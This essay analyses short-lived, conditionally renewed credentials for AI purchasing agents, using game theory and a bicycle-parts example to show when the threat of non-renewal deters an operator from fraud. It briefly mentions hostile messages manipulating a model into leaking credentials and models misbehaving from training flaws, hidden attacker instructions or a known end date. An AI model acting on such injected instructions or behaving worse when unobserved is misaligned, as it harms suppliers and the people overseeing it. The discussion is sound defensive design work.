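# Short-lived renewable credentials as rolling probation for AI agents

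## Credentials, renewal and the last-period problem

A credential, in computing, is a signed digital statement that lets its holder prove who it is or what it may do. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions for someone, need credentials much as a company's buyer needs a letter of authority, because the other party to a transaction wants grounds for dealing with a stranger. A credential can run to a fixed date that everyone knows from the start, or it can last a very short time and continue only as long as its issuer keeps renewing it. If the issuer reviews the holder's recent behaviour before each renewal, the arrangement works like a probation that never ends. A fixed end date weakens one of the main reasons for behaving well in business, the wish to keep doing business. Rolling probation looks like a way around this problem.

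### A purchasing agent and its credential

For example, an agent might buy spare parts for a chain of bicycle repair shops. A small software firm runs the agent and collects a fee on every order. The firm is the operator, the party that gains or loses by what the agent does. Suppliers ship the parts and collect payment a fortnight later, so every order involves some trust. They extend that trust because the agent presents a credential from a trade association, which has checked the firm and signed a statement that this agent may order parts up to a certain value. The association is the issuer, and each supplier is a relying party, meaning it accepts the credential as grounds for dealing with the agent.

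The association signs the credential with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the association issued it and that nobody has altered it. The agent's software has its own private key, and the credential names the matching public key. By signing each order, the software proves that it is the rightful holder and not someone who copied the credential. The language model should have no part in this. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) forbid giving the model any access to the credentials, because a hostile message could manipulate it into disclosing them. Their paper, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, is a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets the internet's technical standards.

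A credential's lifetime is the time from its issue to its expiry. An issuer that wants to end a credential sooner must revoke it. *Beyond DNS* (2025), a proposal for an index of AI agents, describes the usual mechanisms for both: an expiry field in every signed object, and revocation lists that issuers publish and clients query when they deal with an agent. Revocation works only if the association updates its list and the supplier checks it, whereas expiry only requires the supplier to check a date.

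Renewal means the software requests a new credential before the old one expires. An issuer that renews often can therefore easily end the relationship by declining the next request. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials partly as an alternative to revocation.

### Why a known end undoes trust

Suppose the association issues the parts agent a single credential that runs to 31 December, and everybody knows that no other will follow. The operator could defect at any time, taking a short-run gain at the expense of someone who trusted the agent. For example, it could have the agent order a large shipment, sell the parts and never pay the supplier. Defecting in March would be foolish, because the supplier would complain, the association would revoke the credential, and the operator would lose nine months of fees. The operator's continuation value is what it expects to earn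 by staying credentialed, and in March this probably exceeds the value of one stolen shipment.

On 31 December the continuation value is zero. The association has nothing left to withhold, and if suing over one unpaid invoice costs more than the invoice, nothing else deters nonpayment. This is the last-period problem, and it starts before the last day. Suppliers collect payment after a fortnight, so a supplier who ships on an order placed after 17 December discovers the theft only in January. The detection lag is the time between misconduct and the issuer receiving evidence of it, and any misconduct within one detection lag of the end escapes the penalty.

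Suppliers can work this out too, so they will refuse to ship on credit on 31 December. The operator then has no future credit business to lose by cheating on 30 December, so suppliers will refuse credit that day as well. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to 29 December and every earlier day, so nobody ships on credit at all.

This stark conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Everyone must know the end date, follow the reasoning through every step and expect everyone else to do so, and the loss of future business must be the only thing restraining the operator. A bond, meaning money that the association holds and keeps if it finds misconduct, undermines the argument because it gives the operator something to lose even on the final day. A good reputation in another market does the same. How far people and language models follow the argument when they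 face a known end is a question for experiments. The weaker claim that misconduct is a risk in the final stretch holds even if nobody thinks more than a step ahead.

### Three jobs for a short lifetime

The natural remedy is to issue the credential for a day or an hour and keep renewing it, so that there is no known last day. Many security engineers already recommend short lifetimes for agents' credentials, though mostly for reasons unrelated to last periods. A short lifetime can limit the damage from a stolen key, force a fresh identity check, and give the issuer regular occasions to judge conduct.

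Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked keys, compares a key valid for 90 days with a token valid for 15 minutes. The key gives a thief up to 8,640 times as long to use it. The company suggests lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes for assistants that work alongside a user, 15 to 60 minutes for routine background work, and one to six hours for some stages of long autonomous jobs. These limits don't help much if the thief also takes whatever the agent uses to obtain new tokens, and GitGuardian itself warns about leaked refresh tokens. In these cases the operator is the victim, and the thief is an outsider who never expected future business from the association, so losing it is no deterrent.

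An identity check at each renewal tests whether the holder is still the thing the issuer approved. Kasselman and colleagues place what they call posture assessment at issue and renewal. This evaluates the agent's software, its configuration and the machine it runs on, and the result can determine whether the agent gets a credential and how long the credential stays valid. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes how SPIRE, a widely used program for this purpose, carries out such checks. Before issuing a credential, SPIRE compares details such as the account the process runs under and the fingerprint of its software package with the values registered for that identity. The paper also notes that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what the agent will do next. Identity-only renewal checks only whether the holder still controls the name, key or machine.

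A conduct check examines what the holder has done since the last check. For the parts agent, the association would look for complaints and unpaid invoices, and decline to sign if it found them. This is conditional renewal, the only one of the three that should be called probation. The systems look alike from outside because credentials expire and are replaced all day in each of them. But a dishonest operator passes every identity check. Its key is safe, its software is unchanged and it runs on the right machine, so an identity-only issuer would renew its credential every 15 minutes while it cheated one supplier after another.

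Most current advice on agent credentials is based on the risk of theft. Kasselman and colleagues say that credentials should be short-lived "to minimize the risk of credential theft". *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, justifies tokens that expire automatically on the grounds that they reduce the window of exposure. Governments give similar advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, released this guidance with the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

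These documents do address conduct, but usually in another chapter. The same government guidance recommends trust scores that fall when an agent behaves anomalously, and rolling back an agent's autonomy after failures, but it does not connect either measure to credential renewal. Kasselman and colleagues want services to cut an agent's access when they receive a warning signal, such as a suspected token replay, which is a form of revocation before expiry. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) comes somewhat closer to probation. It gives each agent a permanent identity record and short-lived authority, and it includes abnormal call patterns among the grounds for revocation. It also distinguishes suspended agents from retired ones, so an issuer can withdraw authority without erasing the record that probation needs.

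The best lifetime for a credential depends on its purpose. For protection against credential theft, a shorter lifetime is better until renewals start to cause failures. For checking conduct, a lifetime much shorter than the time it takes to detect misconduct adds little. If suppliers take a fortnight to discover non-payment and the credential lasts 15 minutes, the association will renew it 1,344 times before the first complaint. These renewals don't test conduct unless the association has some quicker source of evidence.

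Conduct checks also need a record tied to one agent and one operator, but many firms do not identify their agents separately. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If ten agents share a key, an issuer that finds misconduct can only punish all ten or none.

### A fixed end and a rolling one

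Under the fixed design, the parts agent's operator starts the year with twelve months of fees ahead of it, and that sum shrinks to nothing by the end of the year. Under conditional renewal, the association issues a one-day credential, reviews the complaints each night and issues another if the record is clean. As long as the operator expects this arrangement to continue, the continuation value stays roughly level, and there is no last day from which to start backward induction.

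This requires the association to gather and judge evidence every day and to answer for mistaken refusals. The operator also faces a risk, since a failed refresh mid-job can leave partial changes and lead to repeated actions, as GitGuardian notes. A purchasing agent might, for example, order the same parts twice.

A credential's lifetime alone does not show whether it has conditional renewal or a fixed end. A one-year credential has conditional renewal if the association will renew it after a good year. A ten-minute credential that expires with a single job has a fixed end if the operator expects no more work. So the government agencies' advice to let credentials expire with the job could create many small last periods or none, depending on whether the operator hopes for another job and whether whoever assigns it will know how the previous one went.

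Rolling renewals also end eventually, for example when the association closes its scheme or the operator retires the agent. Once the operator learns that no further renewal is coming, it has a valid credential but no future renewal to lose, like the holder of a fixed-date credential shortly before it expires. The operator's notice is the time between learning this and the credential's expiry. A one-day credential keeps the notice under a day if nobody gives advance warning, but an operator that plans to leave knows before anyone else and can have longer notice.

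### Whose incentives

So far the party with something to lose has been the operator, whose incentives are economic. It wants to keep collecting fees, and it can protect that income by choosing a more reliable model, watching the agent more closely or setting tighter limits on what it may buy. Otsuka and colleagues observe that agents have no legal personhood and that their identity derives from a person or organisation. They also found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Ordinary contract law still binds the operator, but where the law is slow or unclear, the operator's good conduct depends more on the threat of losing the credential.

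The language model that picks the actions receives no fees and often keeps no memory between sessions, and its operator can run a thousand copies of it at once. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) argues from the nature of software that agents do not inherently respond to career or reputational incentives, or face penalties as human decision makers do. Shajari offers no experiment on the point, and the argument could be wrong. A model acquires dispositions in training, from human writing and from rewards, and may learn to pursue future reward or to imitate people who do. Such a model might behave worse when its instructions mention that the work ends today. It might equally behave the same every day, whether the expiry date is fixed or rolling. The model should not hold the credential, so it may not know the expiry date unless someone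 puts it in the prompt.

Conditional renewal can deter an operator who is tempted to misbehave. If the model misbehaves because of a training flaw or an attacker's hidden instruction, the threat of losing its credential won't deter it, because neither cause depends on future renewal. Refusing renewal still takes a dangerous agent out of circulation and gives the operator a reason to repair or replace it. Many real incidents will probably involve both operator temptation and model failure.

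Conditional renewal may remove the incentive to defect in the last period, or it may only move that incentive to the moment when renewal stops. Theory can be used to work out when the threat of refusal outweighs the gain from cheating, and what happens to that threat once the end is foreseeable. Economists have studied people playing repeated games with known and unknown endings, as well as workers on probation and in renewable jobs. Researchers have begun to test language models in similar games. Frequent renewal already works at scale for web and code-signing certificates, though the checks mostly concern identity. Several groups have proposed making an AI agent's authority depend on its record.

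## Theory: what fixed expiry and conditional renewal do to incentives

An operator that cares only about money will compare what it gains by cheating with what it expects to lose afterwards. Economists have a standard way of writing this comparison, and the parts agent is a simple enough example to work through. The credential's lifetime, slow evidence and mistaken refusals to renew each affect one side of the comparison.

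### The incentive condition

Suppose the agent nets its operator 10 a day, in whatever currency, for as long as it keeps its credential. One day the operator sees a chance to take a shipment and never pay for it. Call the gain g. With probability p the association learns of the theft before it decides on renewal, and it then refuses the operator for good. V is the continuation value, the future income that a refusal would take away. Stealing adds g for certain and subtracts V with probability p, so it doesn't pay as long as

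g ≤ p × V

To find V, suppose that every day there is a 1% chance that the arrangement ends without warning, perhaps because the owner of the bicycle shops sells up. The operator collects tomorrow's 10 with probability 0.99, the next day's with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and so on. Adding these up gives

V = 10 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 10 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 990

or about 1,000. If p is 0.8, the expected loss from stealing is about 800, and a one-off gain of 300 doesn't come close to covering it. The chance that tomorrow never comes is always 1%, however long the agent has been working, so the sum is the same on its fifth day and its five-thousandth.

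But a theft worth 900 would be profitable. The association can prevent that by limiting how much the agent may order on credit at any one time, which caps g regardless of the credential's lifetime.

The 10 a day has to be a surplus over what the operator could earn without the credential. If it could make 8 a day in another market, a refusal would cost it only 2 a day. V would fall to about 200 and the expected loss to about 160, so the theft would be profitable. Similarly, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) argue that wages both allocate workers and give them a reason not to shirk, so firms that find shirking especially costly pay more than others. They expected a similar analysis to fit product and credit markets. In a credential scheme, this means that good conduct costs somebody money, because an operator with almost no surplus has almost nothing to lose.

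The condition also assumes that a refused operator can't return right away under a new name, and that the operator has roughly correct beliefs about p. And p has to be the amount by which cheating raises the chance of refusal, because an association that refused four in five operators regardless of their conduct would deter nobody from cheating.

### The same agent with a fixed end date

The single credential that runs to 31 December stops deterring theft in its last weeks, even if the association cancels it as soon as it learns of a theft. Without the 1% chance of an early end, an operator with n days left after today has 10 × n still to earn and expects to lose 8 × n by stealing. That loss exceeds 300 only if n is at least 38, so nothing in the scheme deters the theft when 37 or fewer days remain. Including the 1% chance makes the remaining days worth slightly less and lengthens this window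 to 47 days.

The more a theft is worth, the earlier it becomes attractive. A theft worth 100 becomes attractive in the last 12 days before expiry, and one worth 600 in the last 74. If cancellation doesn't work, stealing is as attractive at the start of the term as at the end.

Backward induction can now proceed in blocks of 37 days instead of single days. If suppliers refuse to ship on credit during the last 37 days, those days are worth nothing to an operator whose income depends entirely on credit. An operator with 74 days left then has only 37 earning days ahead, which puts it in the same position as one with 37 days left, so suppliers should refuse it credit too. A year contains just under ten such blocks, so ten rounds of this reasoning leave no day on which a careful supplier would ship on credit. Most people would not work through ten rounds, but ten is much more plausible than 365.

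Under conditional renewal with a steady 1% chance of ending, no such window opens, because the expected loss stays near 800 every day.

### What a shorter lifetime changes

Misconduct can happen once or continue for as long as the credential works. Suppose the operator could use the agent's access to copy suppliers' confidential price lists and sell them to a rival, earning an extra 20 a day until the credential expires. If revocation isn't working, the operator could earn at most an extra 120 with a 6-day credential and 1,800 with a 90-day one.

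The stolen shipment is different because the operator has the whole 300 on the day it steals, so shortening the credential doesn't reduce its gain. The credential's lifetime doesn't appear in g ≤ p × V. If the association cancels credentials as soon as it learns of a theft, the expected loss is the same for a one-day credential as for a 90-day one.

If credentials can't be cancelled, a longer lifetime softens the punishment slightly, because the thief keeps collecting its ordinary 10 a day until expiry. An operator that steals on the first day of a 6-day credential faces an expected loss of about 750 instead of 790. With a 90-day credential, the loss is about 320, still just enough to deter a theft of 300. The lifetime would have to exceed 97 days for that first-day theft to be profitable. Within the range that security engineers recommend, minutes to days, the lifetime makes practically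 no difference to whether an operator steals a shipment.

With a six-day lifetime, misusing the price lists brings in at most 120, against an expected loss of about 750, so the operator leaves them alone. With a 90-day lifetime, it brings in up to 1,800, or about 1,200 on average after allowing for an early end, against an expected loss of about 320. Misuse becomes profitable at a lifetime of around a month. A short lifetime can therefore deter continuing misuse as well as limit it, provided the association finds out in time for the next renewal.

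### Slow evidence

The credential's lifetime caps the gain from misuse only if evidence of the misuse arrives before renewal. Suppose evidence of the copied price lists takes 30 days to reach the association, which renews a 6-day credential several times in the meantime. If the evidence arrives just after a renewal, the credential has six more days to run. By the time it expires, the misuse will have lasted 36 days and earned up to about 720, six times the cap implied by the 6-day lifetime.

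In general, misuse can continue for the detection lag plus one credential lifetime. Cutting the lifetime from six days to 15 minutes would reduce the 720 only to about 600. Cutting the lag from 30 days to three, with the lifetime still at six days, would reduce it to 180. An issuer that can fund only one improvement should probably choose faster complaints.

The table combines these for an agent whose credential the association can't revoke. The last column gives the expected loss from a one-off theft on a credential's first day, if evidence arrives before the next renewal.

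| Lifetime | Most that misuse at 20 a day can earn, evidence immediate | The same, evidence after 30 days | Expected loss from a one-off theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 620 | 792 |
| 6 days | 120 | 720 | 753 |
| 30 days | 600 | 1,200 | 592 |
| 90 days | 1,800 | 2,400 | 324 |

A lag also weakens the deterrent against stealing the shipment. If refusal comes 30 days late, the thief keeps a month of ordinary income, and the expected loss drops from about 800 to about 590. The theft is still unprofitable. The lag does more harm with a fixed end date, because it lengthens the window in which a gain of 300 is tempting from 37 days to 67.

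When the association reviews conduct, it also has to look back at least as far as the slowest evidence it means to use. If a credential lasts 6 days and evidence takes 30 days to arrive, every complaint concerns conduct from several credentials ago. An association that reviewed only conduct since the last renewal would ignore all of these complaints, p would be zero, and frequent renewal would deter nothing.

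### Mistaken refusals

At every review, the association might also refuse an honest operator by mistake, for example because a supplier filed a complaint against the wrong agent or a bank delayed a payment. Suppose this happens in 2% of reviews and that refusal is again permanent.

With daily renewal, the operator now survives each day with probability 0.99 × 0.98, which is about 0.97. V falls from 990 to about 326, and the expected loss from stealing falls to about 260. The 300 no longer deters itself: an operator that would have paid for the shipment under a perfect review now does better by taking it. (The association is just as likely to catch a thief as before. The operator simply has less to lose, because it expects to lose the credential soon anyway.)

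With a review every six days, the same 2% error rate is about a third of a percent a day. V is then about 750 and the expected loss about 600, so the threat of non-renewal deters misconduct again. If an issuer instead reviewed conduct at every 15-minute renewal with the same error rate, an honest agent would last 50 renewals on average, or twelve and a half hours.

With daily reviews, the association has to keep its error rate below about 1.6% to deter a theft of 300. A stricter check may not help, because it usually catches more thieves but also wrongly refuses more honest operators. Under a laxer daily review that catches only 60% of thieves but wrongly refuses only 0.5% of honest operators, the expected loss from stealing is about 395, so it deters the theft, while the stricter daily review above does not.

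One solution is to review conduct less often than the credential is renewed. The association could renew the credential every 15 minutes after an identity check, which protects against stolen keys, and review conduct every six days. Another is to let operators appeal mistakes. If an honest operator can get its credential back within a week, a 2% daily error rate costs it roughly an eighth of its income instead of two-thirds, and the expected loss from stealing rises back to about 700. This works only if thieves tend to lose their appeals.

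Mistakes in review also affect who joins, which the condition leaves out. An honest operator may decide not to join if its credential is worth 326 instead of 990, while a dishonest one that plans to steal in its first week is hardly affected. A careless review could therefore leave the association with worse operators than it started with, even before any of them changes its behaviour.

### Whether the issuer will carry out the threat

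So far the association has refused every thief it has caught. Lenders face a similar decision when a borrower defaults. In *Macro-Economic Equilibrium and Credit Rationing*, Stiglitz and Weiss (1987) analyse an economy in which loan contracts affect how borrowers behave. Their 1983 model had already treated termination as an incentive.

That earlier model is a two-period version of conditional renewal, with loans in place of credentials. A borrower takes a loan and chooses a project. The lender can't see how risky the project is, but it does see whether the borrower defaults before it decides whether to lend again. Riskier projects are more likely to end in default, so a default is imperfect evidence of a risky choice. If the lender has committed to cutting off defaulters or charging them more in the second period, the borrower has a reason to choose a safer project in the first.

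The result depends on several assumptions. All borrowers are alike, so the lender is not sorting good ones from bad. Borrowers always repay when they can. Most importantly, lenders can commit in advance to how they will respond to a default. Even then, the model can also have equilibria in which some lenders don't punish a first default. And because the model has only two periods, a borrower in the second has no later loan to lose, so the last-period problem applies here too.

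In this model, a careful borrower can default after a run of bad luck and end up with worse terms than borrowers whose prospects are plainly poorer. The lender may have to keep those terms so that its threat stays credible. An association that forgave every plausible excuse would avoid this unfairness but also lower p.

The lender's commitment is probably the weakest point in applying the idea to credentials. A lender with money already at stake may do better by lending more to a struggling borrower than by forcing a default, and a borrower who expects this will worry less about defaulting. Something similar could happen to an association that depends on membership fees, or whose members depend on one large operator for their orders. In the parts agent example, where the expected loss under certain refusal is about 800, stealing 300 stays unattractive as long as the operator thinks the association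 would go through with a refusal at least 38% of the time. That leaves a fair amount of room for leniency, though the daily review with 2% mistakes leaves none.

### Cooperation before a known end

The unravelling argument implies that a credential with a fixed end date can't support trust at any point in its life. But people repeatedly cooperate in laboratory games of known length, and game theorists have identified several conditions under which rational players would too.

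The baseline is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982), each player gets 1 for a round of mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets a (more than 1), and the cooperator gets b (less than 0). If both players know the number of rounds and know each other to be rational, the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round.

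They then suppose that one player thinks there is a small probability, δ, that the other can only play Tit-for-Tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. A selfish player who defects without provocation reveals that it is not limited to Tit-for-Tat. Both players then know they are in the ordinary game, so they defect in every remaining round and earn nothing more. With many rounds left, the selfish player does better by imitating Tit-for-Tat, and the doubtful player, who can foresee this, does well to cooperate.

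The number of rounds in which anyone defects then has an upper limit, and this limit doesn't depend on the length of the game. If the players settle on an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them, nobody defects while more than

1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ) / δ

rounds remain. If a is 1.5, b is −1 and δ is 10%, this comes to 73 rounds. Kreps and colleagues note that the formula is loose. Even if the doubtful player is certain of facing Tit-for-Tat, it allows for defection in the last ten rounds, where one would expect it only in the very last.

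This result suggests that the bad final stretch is a smaller share of a longer job, and that splitting work into jobs that each start from a blank record can repeat that stretch in every job. Using the figure of 73 and treating a day as a round, a single relationship of 1,000 days would have at most 73 days at risk, while ten separate relationships of 100 days, with no record passing between them, could have up to 730.

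The kind of doubt matters, however. In a second model, each player suspects that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then one equilibrium, but so is defection throughout. If only one player has this doubt, both defect from start to finish. So a supplier's vague sense that the operator might be decent isn't enough by itself. In the stronger model, the supplier suspects that the operator follows a particular pattern, paying those who ship and retaliating against those who don't, and a dishonest operator has a reason to copy it.

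Besides reputation, a final stretch with something still at stake can prevent unravelling. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions a long enough game of known length can sustain, on average, almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. The main condition is that each player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-round game. The players can then agree to finish with the better equilibrium for those who have behaved and the worse one for those who haven't.

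On the last day of trade on credit between a supplier and an operator, the only stable outcome is that the supplier doesn't ship. But the final weeks could consist of prepaid orders, where there is nothing to steal, placed through either of two ordering systems. Each system works only if both sides use it, so neither side gains by switching alone and both systems are stable. One of them is worth 10 a day more to the operator. The supplier could then promise to use that system in the final weeks if the operator's record is clean, and the other if it isn't. Ending with 38 such days would deter a theft of 300 on any earlier day, by the same calculation as before, though a bond would do this more simply.

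The theorem works because the number of closing rounds needed for the threat is fixed, however long the whole game lasts, as Smith (1995) explains in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*. In a long game, those rounds have a negligible effect on the average payoff. Before the closing rounds, ordinary threats about the future are enough to deter deviation.

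Smith also found that not every player needs something at stake at the end. In his three-player example, only one player has two different equilibrium payoffs. The threat of losing the better one makes that player willing to act in a way that gives the second player something to lose, and together those two can put pressure on the third. If the players don't discount the future, the game must last at least five rounds before the second player has anything at stake and at least 19 before the third does. In a credential scheme, a hosting company or the association itself might play the part of the first player if it still cared about its standing after the operator had stopped caring.

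The condition is also necessary. If no such chain reaches a player, that player gets its one-round payoff in every equilibrium, however long the game is. So for plain trade on credit with a known last day and perfectly rational parties, a ten-year credential is no better than a ten-day one.

*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) brings these results together by treating any repeated game as a finite game followed by an end-game. If the end-game contains a large enough threat, whatever its source, the earlier rounds can sustain cooperation. The threat can even come from players who ignore small gains. In the parts agent's fixed-date year, the net gain from stealing with n days left is 300 − 8n. An operator that ignored gains of 100 or less would be a danger only in the last 24 days, instead of the last 37.

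### Ends that are not common knowledge

Unravelling also requires the last day to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the date, knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. If the supplier thinks the operator might expect another week of business, the supplier has a reason to ship today, and the operator has a reason to pay.

Mutual cooperation can occur in equilibrium even when both players know that the number of rounds is finite, if each has private information about that number. This assumption is milder than the one used in older explanations of cooperation, that the players have no idea how long the game will last. The older assumption is hard to believe when a credential has an expiry date.

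Neyman's *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages is not Commonly Known* (1999) shows that players can cooperate even when they have very little doubt about the length of the game. They always know the length to within a fixed margin, which an earlier version of the argument puts at a single round. With probability close to one, they know it exactly, each knows that the other knows it, and so on through a number of layers that grows in proportion to the length of the game. The actual length departs from its average by an exponentially small amount. Cooperation is still possible because the number of layers, though large, is finite.

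Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, reaches a similar conclusion for players who each privately know a deadline by which the game must end. Cooperation can survive even if the deadlines are so strongly correlated that the end is almost common knowledge. Her main application is a partnership heading for dissolution, which resembles the situation of an operator and an association that both suspect the scheme is winding down.

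These theorems show that cooperation is possible, but players may still fail to achieve it. In the laboratory study *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), one player gets the true number of rounds as a signal and the other gets a number five lower. Both know that the end is near, but neither can be sure that the other has the right number. Cooperating until the second-last round is an equilibrium, and so is defecting from the start.

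A private end date also doesn't protect anyone against the operator that knows it. Suppliers who suspect nothing will keep shipping even when the operator has fewer than 38 days of income left to lose.

### Endless renewal that still fails

Rolling renewal with no end date does not necessarily avoid these problems. Benoît and Krishna (1998) argue that an infinite horizon is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation. They give an example of a prisoner's dilemma with no last round, in which the chance of another round starts high and declines towards one half. Each player gets 2 a round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone loses 3. If a player who defects alone gets 5, the only equilibrium outcome is permanent defection, however slowly the chance of continuing declines. If that player gets 4 and the decline is slow enough, almost any outcome becomes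 possible.

The incentive condition explains the difference. Late in the game, future cooperation is worth about 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2. Defecting gains a player 5 − 2 = 3 in one version and 4 − 2 = 2 in the other. In the first version, the gain exceeds the value of future cooperation, so players will defect once the chance of continuing has fallen far enough. Everyone can foresee this, so cooperation unravels back to the first round, as it would with a fixed end date.

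The equivalent threshold for the parts agent is a daily chance of ending of about 2.6%. Above that, the expected loss from stealing falls below 300. Suppose the association renews every day and has announced no closing date, but its funding looks less secure each year and everyone expects the daily chance of closure to eventually pass 2.6% and stay there. Suppliers who think that far ahead will plan to stop shipping on credit at that point. The operator then has a last day of credit business, even though no credential states the date.

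## Theory: what happens when renewal stops

Conditional renewal deters the parts agent's operator because the operator ordinarily expects many more days of fees. That expectation eventually ends. The association may retire the agent or shut down, or the operator may foresee a refusal or decide to leave. The operator's behavior then depends on who knows about the ending in advance and on how long the credential keeps working after that.

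### Retirement with notice

Suppose the association announces that it will stop renewing the credential in 60 days because the language model behind the agent is out of date. Little changes for the first 23 days, but theft is profitable during the last 37, as it was at the end of a fixed-date credential.

So rolling renewal moves the dangerous window from the expiry date to the end of the notice period. This is an improvement if agents are retired less often than their credentials would otherwise have expired. An association that retires each agent after three years exposes suppliers to one such window in that time, whereas three non-renewable annual credentials would expose them to three. Replacing agents every six months would be worse than issuing non-renewable annual credentials, because suppliers would face two windows a year instead of one.

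A shorter notice also helps, because a week's notice leaves at most seven days without deterrence. Slow evidence makes the problem worse, since the 67-day window that goes with a 30-day lag would cover the whole notice period.

Whether suppliers hear the announcement also matters. If they do, and the operator depends on credit orders, they can reason backwards from the end date as before and refuse credit from the day of the announcement. If only the operator hears, suppliers keep shipping to a firm that no longer cares about the association's opinion. Telling everyone is safer, but the operator then has to prepay for its orders for two months.

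The association could instead decline to renew one morning without warning. With a one-day credential, the operator then has no period it knows to be its last, unless it saw the refusal coming. Often it could. Developers of language models tend to publish retirement dates for old versions, so an operator whose agent runs on one can look up the date. Orders may also dwindle as the bicycle shops try out a replacement. Theft pays once the operator puts the daily chance of an ending above about 2.6%, so a clue that raises its estimate from 1% to just over that level is enough. Falling orders can also make theft pay without changing that estimate, because the operator has less future income to lose. This happens if fees drop from 10 a day to less than about 3.80.

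Choosing the retirement date at random helps less than one might expect. Suppose the association secretly picks a day from the coming year. With 200 possible days left, the operator expects about 100 more days of fees, which is enough to deter stealing. With 75 left, it expects about 37, and stealing becomes more profitable. The agent has about a one in five chance of still being in service by then, and everyone can foresee the problem. A constant daily chance of retirement avoids it, but the association must then be willing to retire a working agent at random, and the shops would lose their buyer overnight with orders still in transit. That may be tolerable for brake pads, but I doubt anyone would accept it for a hospital's drug orders.

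### Waiting for a refusal

An operator can also know that it will fail the next check. Perhaps it has already stolen one shipment and is waiting for the supplier to complain, or the association has told it that a review went badly. It will be refused renewal whatever it does now, so a second theft brings no further penalty. Stigler (1974) made the general point in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that someone who already expects the maximum penalty has no reason to hold back from further offences.

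A short lifetime limits how long an operator can use a credential after learning that it won't be renewed. If the association can't revoke credentials and tells the operator on the first day of a 90-day credential that it won't renew, the operator has 90 days with no renewal left to lose, compared with 15 minutes for a 15-minute credential. A short lifetime doesn't remove the delay in detecting theft, however, because a thief knows about the theft before anyone else does. If detection takes 14 days, the thief has up to 104 days with the 90-day credential and still has about 14 with the 15-minute one.

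This also changes the decision to steal for the first time. An operator that can take a shipment worth 300 every day for a fortnight would gain 4,200 and lose 990 in future fees, so even certain refusal won't deter it. The association's credit cap solves this if it covers the agent's total unpaid invoices with all suppliers, because one theft then uses up the agent's allowance. To enforce such a cap, the association needs to see every supplier's open invoices, which suppliers may not want to share.

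It can also leave an offender something to lose. Suppose a first theft brings a 60-day suspension and a second brings permanent refusal. The suspension costs the operator about 450, or 360 after allowing for the chance of escaping detection, which is still enough to deter a theft of 300. An operator awaiting suspension can still earn about 540 afterwards, so stealing again carries an expected loss of about 430. However, the suspension doesn't deter a first theft worth 400, while permanent refusal for a first offense would.

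Another option, which Akerlof and Katz (1989) consider in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, is for an employer that catches a worker shirking to hide the fact until the worker is about to retire. This makes the threat larger, because a worker dismissed then loses everything and has no time to earn elsewhere. The strategy fails once the worker realises what has happened, and Akerlof and Katz add that it could lead to unjust-dismissal suits in some American states and would break the rules in many European countries.

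Appeals protect honest operators from mistaken refusals, but an operator can't contest a complaint that the association keeps secret. Disclosing the complaint, however, warns a guilty operator that it will soon lose its credential. It is probably sensible to freeze credit first and hear the appeal afterwards. An honest operator loses some business while it waits, but the freeze is most needed in its case, because an operator that expects a false complaint to put it out of business has as little to lose by cheating as a dishonest one.

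### When the issuer disappears

If the association goes bankrupt without warning, the operator learns of it on the day, and its last period is whatever remains of its credential. That is under a day with daily renewal and up to three months with a quarterly credential. Before the bankruptcy its incentives were normal, because the chance of a sudden closure was already part of the 1%. This is the one ending in which short renewals come close to removing the incentive. (It has to be sudden. If the association has been missing its rent since spring, operators will treat the closure much like an announced retirement.)

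An outage is harder to judge because the operator has to guess whether the association will come back. If the operator expects the servers to return by the afternoon with its record intact, it still has about 990 to protect. The greater harm from an outage is to honest agents. A four-hour failure stops every agent that relies on a 15-minute credential, while most agents with one-day credentials would keep working.

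Suppliers could agree to accept expired credentials during an outage, but this gives every operator an extra renewal, including those about to fail their check. Those operators would even have a reason to cause the outage. Reviewing the outage period afterwards restores the deterrent for operators that want to stay. If the issuer closed permanently, another issuer would need to take over the complaints file.

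### An operator that picks its own date

A random end restrains an operator because it can't tell which day will be the last, but an operator that plans to leave knows the date. Suppose the software firm decides in April to shut its purchasing business on 30 June and tells nobody. From about 24 May, stealing a shipment is profitable. The association still renews the credential every night because the firm's record is spotless, and suppliers still ship because the credential is renewed. Shortening the credential's lifetime from a day to a minute would not change this.

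This is worse than an announced retirement because suppliers have no warning, so they can't protect themselves by asking for payment in advance, and the operator can wait for the largest order of the season. Conditional renewal does not reduce this incentive. The firm could also come back under another name, much as criminals who lost code-signing certificates have registered new accounts.

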